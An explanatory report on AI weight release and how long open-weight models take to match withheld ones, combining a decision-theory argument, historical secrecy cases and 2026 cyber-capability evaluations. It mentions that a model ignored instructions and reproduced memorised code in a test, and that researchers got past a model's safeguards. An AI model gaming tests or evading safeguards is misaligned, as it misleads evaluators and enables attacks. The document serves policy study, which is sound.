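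A longer lag may also mean that defenders have much better models by the time an equivalent becomes public. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, has suggested that a minor laboratory might publish the equivalent of an early-2027 model in 2028. He expects that governments would by then have far more powerful systems that could find and stop a terrorist group using it. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, disputes this, arguing that stopping every such group would require worldwide surveillance, which no country could introduce in time or impose alone. The lag helps defenders only to the extent that they can use their better models where the attackers are.

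### When the least cautious developer decides

A published model is available to everyone, even if every other developer would have kept it private. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations like this, in which several people can each take an action that affects everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but each has to judge whether the action would do more good than harm. The more people there are, the more likely it is that one of them is too optimistic and goes ahead.

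In their model, the action has a true value *V*, and each person sees *V* plus a random error. Somebody acts if their own estimate is above zero. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and there are *N* people, the chance that at least one of them wrongly takes a harmful action is

1 − F(−V)^N.

Suppose that publishing an AI model does harm equal to the typical error in judging that harm (in the mathematical model, *V* = −1, with normally distributed errors whose standard deviation is 1). A single developer would wrongly publish about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer publishes rises to about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten, even though each is no more likely to publish than before.

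The formula also gives the effect of one developer's restraint. If one of four developers always refuses to publish, the chance of release falls from 50% to 40%. If one of ten refuses, it falls only from 82% to 79%. Restraint matters most at the frontier, where few organisations can build a comparable model, and much less once dozens can. The formula may seem to support the "built anyway" argument because somebody will publish if there are enough developers, but that doesn't make restraint pointless while there are few.

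Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position act less readily on their own judgement. They could pool their information, accept a majority vote, or act only if the benefit appears to exceed a margin that grows with the number of people. In one version of the model, the best margin is about half the typical error in judging the benefit when there are two people, and about the full error when there are four. A developer that instead reasons that somebody else will publish anyway lowers its own standard because it expects someone else's to be low. If several developers do this, they bring about the release that each predicted.

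GPT-2 fits the pattern fairly well, because several groups could publish, some chose not to, and the team that went ahead believed it was acting for the public good. Talking to other researchers changed Leahy's mind, which is consistent with the proposal to share reasoning. The Brown team had tried several times to reach the model's developers with technical questions and got no answer.

Among other things, the model leaves out that real developers also want money and influence, and that they read each other's work, so their mistakes are not independent. Commey points out that commercial motives can favor either publishing or withholding. A company may publish to win users while others bear the harm, or withhold to protect its subscriptions and say the reason is safety.

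Bostrom and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own argument, which is that many people now admired for advancing knowledge or exposing wrongdoing acted against their peers' wishes. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, defends unilateral action on the whole. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by saying that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential. They add that the problem is worse when nobody can undo the action, which is the case with published weights.

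### A worked example

In an illustration with invented numbers, a developer has a model that an open rival will match in 5 months. If the developer publishes the weights now, attackers will use them to do 10 units of extra harm a month, and defenders will use them to prevent 4. Publishing therefore adds a net 6 units of harm a month, or 30 before the rival arrives. After that, everyone has an equivalent model whether or not the developer published, so publishing makes no further difference to the amount of harm.

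If the rival is only 1 month away, the net harm from publishing falls to 6 units. If the rival is 5 months away but defenders could prevent 12 units a month, publishing would reduce harm by 2 units a month, or 10 in total, and withholding would be a mistake. A short lag makes the decision matter less, but publishing is the better choice only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

The example also assumes that the developer knows when the rival will publish. Solaiman and colleagues recall that before announcing GPT-2, OpenAI was unsure whether and how quickly others would release similar systems. If there is a one-in-four chance that the rival takes a year longer than expected, the average lag is 8 months and the expected cost of publishing rises from 30 units to 48.

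Now add a covert holder, perhaps a state, which already has such a model and uses it to do 8 units of harm a month. Defenders who don't know that the capability exists can do nothing about it. If somebody warned them, they could cut the harm to 5. Publishing the weights would serve as a warning, but the developer could also announce what its model can do and keep the weights private. Over the 5 months, with defenders preventing 4 units a month as before, the totals are:

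| The developer's choice | Harm by the covert holder | Net harm from the published weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Publish the weights | 25 | 30 | 55 |
| Warn, but keep the weights private | 25 | 0 | 25 |

The warning saves 15 units, and the developer can give it without publishing the weights. Publishing them is worse here than saying nothing. So if a secret builder would leave the public unaware of a capability, the developer has good reason to disclose that it exists but little reason to release it.

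A warning can also cause harm. If it spurred the rival to publish a month earlier, it would add 6 units, for a total of 31, which is still better than silence. Publishing becomes better than warning if defenders need the weights themselves and can use them to prevent 12 units a month, which brings the total down to 15. A developer in that position might still do better by giving the model to selected defenders first, provided they include the people whose systems the covert holder is attacking.

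## What happened when earlier technologies were developed in secret?

If people will build a powerful technology regardless of what anyone publishes, earlier attempts at secrecy and restraint should provide evidence of it. Historians know a good deal about four such attempts: research on nuclear fission from 1939, a kind of encryption that a British intelligence agency invented and kept secret, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and a pause in genetic engineering that biologists publicly agreed to.

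### Nuclear fission and the paper from Paris

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium atom, and published the result almost immediately. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split atom released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might power a bomb. He had thought of such a reaction in 1933 and had persuaded the British government to keep his patent on it secret. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) reports that the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea in 1934 but did not publish it. After news of fission spread in January 1939, three more physicists had the idea within about a week.

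Szilard wanted laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark to share their results privately. Journals would record when each paper arrived, so that its authors kept the credit, but delay printing it. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses the physicists' letters to show that the plan nearly worked. By early April 1939, Columbia University's physicists had delayed their own papers, a rival group in Washington had agreed to cooperate, and the editor of the *Physical Review*, the main American journal, was helping. Two leading British physicists had promised support.

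Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. He disliked secrecy on principle, but the team also had practical reasons. They doubted that every laboratory would keep to the pact, and if someone else published first, they might lose both the credit and the money for research on nuclear power. They expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A press report had also wrongly suggested that an American laboratory had already announced their main result. As far as they could tell, the proposal came from two refugees on the edge of American physics, and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, had written to Joliot-Curie in February without mentioning secrecy.

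On 22 April the French team published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Weart finds that the paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, which began official research, and that it may have done the same in the Soviet Union. These governments would probably have started soon anyway, since fission itself was public. But only two groups were then making this measurement, and the other had been willing to wait. Joliot-Curie's paper ended the restraint, which he had thought futile partly because he expected others to break it.

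### What the American silence delayed

Szilard kept trying, and in early 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made graphite a good material for slowing neutrons inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested withholding the result, but agreed when a senior colleague asked. In May Louis Turner, at Princeton, worked out that a reactor should turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that would also split. He agreed to delay his paper. After a Berkeley team published a related discovery in June, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks a committee he led controlled American publication on the subject, without government involvement.

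The graphite secret may have mattered most. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might have changed the course of the war. Ord's history makes this less certain. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the countries that needed it apparently didn't notice, though a paper by Fermi would presumably have had more readers.

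Withholding Turner's idea affected Germany and the Soviet Union differently. Ord reports that German scientists worked out the plutonium route themselves in July 1940, two months after the Americans, so secrecy gained almost nothing against Germany. Soviet scientists learned of it only in 1943, through spies. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of a case study by the researcher Katja Grace, concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

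### Flyorov's letter

Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, found that new foreign papers on uranium had stopped appearing. He concluded that the work had become secret because other countries were trying to build a bomb. The biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich* describes a series of letters he sent in 1941 and 1942 to scientists, officials and Stalin.

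The evidence suggests that Flyorov's letter to Stalin played a smaller part in the origin of the Soviet bomb than people often say. A spy in London confirmed in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* (Dyakov and Gurevich, 2013), a history of the Ioffe Institute's part in the Soviet project, records that by October Soviet intelligence had the text of a British report on the military use of atomic energy. Flyorov wrote to Stalin the following April. One of his letters reached the official in charge of wartime science, but the fate of the originals is unclear. According to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, the letter would probably not have been enough without the stolen report.

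Open publications had already given Soviet scientists a case for a weapons programme. In February 1941, Maslov's *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged military research on atomic energy and cited recent papers, most of them foreign. Soviet leaders later received another warning, based on the disappearance of such papers from foreign journals. They acted only once they had also obtained stolen documents, and serious work began in the spring of 1943.

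The American moratorium was hardly a secret. During the war, TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of scientific journals and noted that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

### The bomb after Hiroshima

The American bomb programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak and cost $1.8 billion, or roughly $30 billion in 2016 money. The public did not learn of it until August 1945, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist working on it, had already been passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

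Ord argues that one of the most important secrets was that an atomic bomb could work. A government that didn't know this risked spending a fortune on nothing. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it could, and Stalin authorised a crash programme at once. Days later the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account meant to separate what scientists could now discuss from what they had to keep secret. The first version mentioned reactor poisoning, which can stop a reactor from working, but the second left it out. Soviet readers compared the two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

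American officials argued over what they had revealed about the atomic bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, cared most about technical details, while his critics thought a general outline would save a rival more time. The historian Michael Gordin mostly sides with the critics.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, with considerable help from stolen information. The hydrogen bomb is a better test of whether a rival would have developed the technology alone. Holloway reports in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) that American secrets prompted Soviet interest in the weapon, but the early designs that Fuchs passed on did not work. American physicists found a workable design in spring 1951, and Soviet physicists reached their own version in early 1954, so a determined state still built the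 weapon after a delay of about three years.

People can also be wrong to expect that a rival will build something. Many of the scientists who urged America to build the atomic bomb believed they were racing Germany. The essay *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided in 1942 against a project on the American scale. The Americans did not know this, and they built the weapon they had feared Germany would build.

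### Encryption that GCHQ kept to itself

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, realised that the recipient could help with the encryption instead. In *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, Singh compares this to the recipient sending out an open padlock, which anybody can snap shut on a box but only the recipient can unlock.

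Ellis showed in January 1970 that this was possible in principle, but he did not know enough number theory to make it practical. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a way in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends the product, *N*, openly. The sender turns the message into a number, *M*, and sends

C = M^N mod N,

which is the remainder after dividing M^N by *N*. The recipient can recover *M* using the two primes. An eavesdropper would have to work them out from *N*, which is very hard if they are large enough. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a different method soon afterwards.

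In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea and a method almost identical to one of Williamson's. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, described RSA. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis regards RSA as a variant of Cocks's method. None of these five researchers knew about the British work, which GCHQ did not disclose until December 1997.

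The secrecy may have set the public back three to six years, and GCHQ seems to have gained little from it. An internal note by Ellis from December 1977, found by a contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange, describes the technique as only then "being considered for possible applications". Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British never saw it as a way to distribute keys and never thought of digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. He seems to overstate the point about keys, since Ellis's account starts with the armed forces' trouble with them. But the researchers who worked in public turned the idea into a new field, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits their work as the foundation of most everyday internet security.

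By 1997, disclosing GCHQ's work changed little except who got credit for it. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that GCHQ had made the same discovery he had. GCHQ first released retyped copies of its papers, so one security researcher suspected they had been altered. Scans of two of the papers later closely matched the retyped copies.

Of the four cases, this one best supports the view that others will develop a secret technology without help. The public researchers needed no leak or hint, and the work took a few good mathematicians rather than a factory. The case is a poor guide to dangerous technology, though, because most people who use encryption use it to protect themselves.

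### A weapons programme under a treaty that banned it

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. The Soviet Union signed it, then expanded its germ weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make civilian medicines and vaccines while developing weapons for the military. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme had employed about 60,000 people. They worked on plague, anthrax, smallpox and other diseases, and tried to make some strains resistant to antibiotics.

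Open science had helped the programme begin. Foreign researchers were publishing ways to move genes between organisms, and the Soviet biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded the country's leaders that these methods could produce new weapons.

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the military site, but some outside scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the Soviet explanation plausible. It took more than a decade to settle the cause. In 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Meselson led a team to the city. They mapped where victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the site. Farm animals had died further along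 the same line.

Western governments learned the size of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme far larger than those governments had imagined. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and their experts visited four sites in January 1991. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992. That year Boris Yeltsin, Russia's new president, admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to end. Foreign inspectors never entered the main military laboratories, so outsiders still can't be sure that all of it ended.

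The programme stayed secret for about fifteen years although tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of whom knew only their own part. A treaty is stronger than a publication norm, yet it did not stop a state that was willing to cheat. The case therefore supports the "built anyway" argument for states, but it does little to support publication. If Western biologists had published recipes for better weapons in 1975, they would have helped Biopreparat and anyone else who wanted them, without exposing the programme. Disclosure helped in this case because defectors revealed who was breaking the treaty and where.

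### Asilomar

The same advances in genetics led other biologists to postpone some experiments. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to defer two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

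As far as anyone knows, no one broke the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they judged more dangerous, and to keep deferring the riskiest ones. The US National Institutes of Health turned this agreement into formal guidelines in June 1976. Some experiments were delayed by seven months and others by closer to two years. Researchers later found the risks smaller than they had feared, and the institutes relaxed the rules.

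Several things made restraint easier than in 1939. The request came from the field's leaders, including some who had invented the methods. Few laboratories could do the work, and most depended on public funders who could enforce the later rules. Nobody had to give up the research permanently. But commercial pressure soon tested the arrangement. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA before the institutes had approved it.

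Soviet scientists attended the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA while Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, was growing at home. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda. Open restraint worked among scientists who published and could see what their colleagues were doing, but it gave them no way to find out about secret laboratories.

### How long others took

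For several of these secrets, the dates show how long other people needed to make the same discovery without a leak:

| Secret | First found | Found again independently | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor could make plutonium for a bomb | United States, May 1940 | Germany, July 1940 | 2 months |
| Graphite suits a reactor | United States, spring 1940 | Soviet Union, 1940; Germany, never during the war | Under a year, or over five |
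| A workable hydrogen bomb design | United States, spring 1951 | Soviet Union, early 1954 | About 3 years |
| Encryption without a shared secret, in principle | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Cocks's practical method | GCHQ, November 1973 | MIT, April 1977 | About 3½ years |

Most of the gaps are short by the standards of history, which favours the "built anyway" argument, but defenders could do a great deal with three years. The graphite row shows how much can depend on chance, since one bad measurement put German scientists off an idea that others confirmed fairly easily.

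These examples also include only the secrets that came out. GCHQ disclosed its work by choice, and Ellis wrote that agencies normally do so only when secrecy has no further use. The bomb became public because America dropped it, and Biopreparat became public because insiders left and the state collapsed. A secret project that ended quietly might have left no trace. If, for illustration, such secrets had a 3% chance of coming out each year, 43% would still be hidden after 28 years, about as long as GCHQ hid Ellis's idea.

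The record probably misses a lot of restraint as well, because few historians study technologies that nobody built. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects examples, including geoengineering (the deliberate alteration of the climate), which it values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The examples were chosen as cases of restraint, so they can show that people sometimes resist strong incentives but not how often.

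### Where AI differs

Ord warns against assuming that later technologies will develop as the bomb did, partly because companies rather than governments at war may develop them. Training a frontier model also costs perhaps a hundredth of what the bomb programme did in today's money, so many more organisations can afford to try. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) argues that the cost of a given advance falls exponentially, so that over time it goes from impossible to inevitable. If so, "someone will build it anyway" may be false of a capability one year and true a few years later. Having more builders also makes restraint harder to coordinate. Szilard needed the agreement of only a handful of laboratories and still failed because of one.

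The bomb and Cocks's method differed most in how easily they could be copied. By June 1945 Fuchs had given Soviet scientists a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, but they still had to check it, find uranium, and build reactors and a plant to extract the plutonium, which took four years. Cocks's method was much easier to copy, because anyone who read it could program a computer to use it. A paper about a new AI model is somewhat like Fuchs's description, because the reader still has to pay for the training, whereas published weights are closer to Cocks's method.

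## How soon do others match a model that was withheld?

Measurements from 2026 suggest that open-weight AI models gain a capability three to seven months after it first appears in a closed model. This delay is called the diffusion lag. By comparison, public researchers took years to catch up with GCHQ's secret work on encryption.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers give an open-weight model a set of tasks, find the earliest closed model that did about as well, and count the months between the two releases.

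*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), used two kinds of test to compare models' hacking ability. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while eight usually need ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

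The other test is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had indicated a lag of six to ten months.

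The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although it did not get as far. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28. Once an open-weight model catches up, people may be able to use the capability far more often for the same money.

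AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Nobody defends the networks, and setting off alarms doesn't count against a model. When a model stalls, AISI can't tell whether it lacks the hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the open models to perform at their best, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

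CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, combines many tests into one score. It uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, from the record of which models solved which tasks. On CAISI's scale, an extra *d* points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by

10^(d/400).

If one model solves a task half the time, a model rated 100 points higher should solve it about 64% of the time. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 across all subjects, a lag of six months.

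### Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

These averages don't show how much time a developer gains by withholding a particular model. The clearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but made available only to selected defenders (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). AISI tested it and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that April and counted both among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. In July, AISI would not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

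At that point the best of them were well behind. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* compared it with the strongest American models. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and tries to build the most powerful attack it can. The American models built the most powerful kind, which lets an attacker run any code, for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

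Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published its weights about two weeks later. In September, Fasano and colleagues of Anthropic reported that it was close behind Mythos Preview at building complete attacks without help. Vonk (2026) summarises their results in *Open weights, no brakes*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. On a second test, with 100 tasks drawn from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both scored zero on that test.

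These differences are small enough to be due to chance. On ExploitBench the gap is 1.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points. The two models may be equally good at these tasks, or Mythos Preview may be somewhat better.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and built a web page that combined them and could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This test usefully supplements the benchmark scores, because a model may have read about the known flaws in ExploitBench during training.

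The three approaches that got the team past GLM-5.3's safeguards failed on Claude, but Vonk notes that two of them need access that Anthropic does not give users. The difference therefore reflects who holds the weights as well as how carefully each company trained its model to refuse.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. As Vonk points out, it doesn't publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Other organisations' scores on ExploitBench, with partial credit for weaker attacks, are therefore a helpful check:

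| Who ran the test | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| Z.ai | – | 54.4% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | – | 52.1% |

CAISI's figures support Anthropic's claim that the two models are close on this kind of task. They don't show that GLM-5.3 is better, because CAISI tested the models two months apart and may have counted attempts differently. Neither CAISI nor the Japanese institute sells a competing model.

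CAISI also concluded that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models overall in hacking. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, where the best American score was 100%, and 9.4% on ExploitGym, another test of building attacks, where the best American score was 44.4%. This is consistent with Anthropic's study because Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the model it had withheld in April, while CAISI compared it with the best American models it had tested by September, which had improved since then.

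Judging by these tests, withholding Mythos Preview kept a model of that strength out of general circulation for a little over four months, counting to Z.ai's announcement, or just under five, counting to the release of the weights. Under the baseline assumptions of Commey's mathematical model, a one-year head start protects defenders about 70% of the time. As a rough estimate on the same assumptions, a head start of four and a half months would protect them about half the time.

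OpenAI, a rival with similar resources, caught up much sooner. In CAISI's tests, its GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, slightly above Mythos Preview's 65.6%, though it trailed on ExploitBench with 40.7%. But OpenAI kept the model's weights private, so the outer guardrails stayed in place.

### Why the figures differ

| Measurement, all from 2026 | Open-weight model | Lag |
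|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack, July | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking, July | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects, July | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking, September | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general benchmarks, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |

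The Epoch AI figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used the research group's index of hacking ability. Only a month earlier, CAISI had estimated that the same model, GLM-5.3, was four months behind. The two organisations may have counted to different dates, which would explain part of the difference. If GLM-5.3 is about as good as Mythos Preview, it was four months behind on the day Z.ai announced it and six months behind by mid-October. A lag counted to the present keeps growing until somebody publishes a better open model. The organisations also used different tests, which could explain the difference just as well.

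Raschka's three months is the shortest figure and comes from general benchmarks, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking than in other subjects. The choice of tests within a subject seems to matter at least as much as the subject. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%, both too close to the maximum to show much of a gap. On PortBench, where a model rewrites software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%.

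PortBench is also private, so developers cannot train their models on it. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found the model well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own private software test. A lag estimated from developers' claims, or from tests with public answers, will tend to be too short. The security company Irregular found a similar problem with GLM-5.3, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers had told it not to, so it reached right answers without showing the skill they wanted to measure.

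Among hacking skills, open models have come closest to catching up in finding flaws. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives Z.ai's own results, in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 shows no lag on that test, but it trailed on ExploitBench, with 54.4% against 78.0%. CyberGym scores are also easy to overrate. noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that the paper introducing the test reported 759 crashes, of which only nine were confirmed as new flaws after people checked them.

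Open models are furthest behind on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of the ten attacks in a similar set. AISI also found that GLM-5.2 was further behind on the network attack than on short tasks.

Small technical choices in testing can change which model appears to be ahead. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3, the model scored 3.8%, below its predecessor's 17.5%. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 had never sent anything to the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 flaws. The institute changed how its software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52.1%, above the 32.6% it had recorded for Claude Opus 4.8. With the same weights, Z.ai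 could thus have appeared to have gone backwards or to have overtaken a strong closed model. The institute warns that failing to find an ability under one set of conditions does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, since attackers can change the conditions.

The same model can also get very different scores under different scoring rules. Anthropic counted only complete attacks, scored each attempt separately, and got 12% for GLM-5.3. CAISI gave partial credit, took the best of three attempts, and got 61%. Even without partial credit, a model that succeeds in 12% of independent attempts will succeed at least once in three attempts about 32% of the time. One organisation's score for an open model therefore can't be reliably compared with another's score for a closed one.

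It is hard to say whether the lag is still shrinking. AISI's figures suggest it shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, but CAISI's two estimates for hacking were both about four months.

### What shortens the lag

Z.ai took about two months to go from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, both versions share a base model, and every gain came from post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. The company calls the resulting hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected, but some growth can hardly have been surprising after such training.

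In the Japanese institute's corrected tests, the extra training raised the average ExploitBench score from 21.0% to 52.1%. GLM-5.3 reached the most severe grade of attack on eight of the 41 flaws, up from none for GLM-5.2.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another organisation with enough hardware and skill could have tried similar training on them. CAISI's July assessment correctly described the model Z.ai had published, but it could not show how much stronger that model would become with two more months of work. Tests that a developer runs before deciding whether to release a model have the same limitation.

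Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, can also save a follower time because the follower doesn't have to work out for itself how to train a model to solve hard problems. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but very little hacking.

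The explanation fits the scores, but so does a simpler one, that Moonshot put less effort into hacking. Any copying from Fable 5 must also have been quick, because the export-control order meant that Anthropic had offered the model to the public for only about 18 days when Kimi K3 came out.

Developers also learn from one another in more ordinary ways. ExploitBench is public, and a company could use its automatic scoring to train a model as well as to test one. Rivals learned from Anthropic's announcement in April that a model could build complete attacks on its own, much as other governments learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb would work. It isn't known whether the news changed Z.ai's plans.

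Some groups may be able to match a withheld model without training one themselves. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports a claim by Aisle, a security company, that its system of AI agents outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so the claim needs checking, but better software around a weaker model can plausibly close some of the gap. If someone stole or leaked a withheld model's weights, whoever received them would match it immediately.

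### What lengthens it

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A company with fewer chips has to train less often, try fewer ideas and give its models less practice. It also needs many of the same chips to serve customers. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, where the leading open-weight developers are based. In June the head of SecurityPal AI, an American company, told Axios that China lacked both the chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

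Two months later, Z.ai announced a model that roughly matched one Anthropic had withheld in April. The chip shortage may be one reason Chinese models stay some months behind, but they still follow closely. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the gains are in a fairly narrow set of skills. A company with limited chips may be able to keep up by concentrating them on one or two subjects, in which case the lag would be short for hacking and longer for other subjects.

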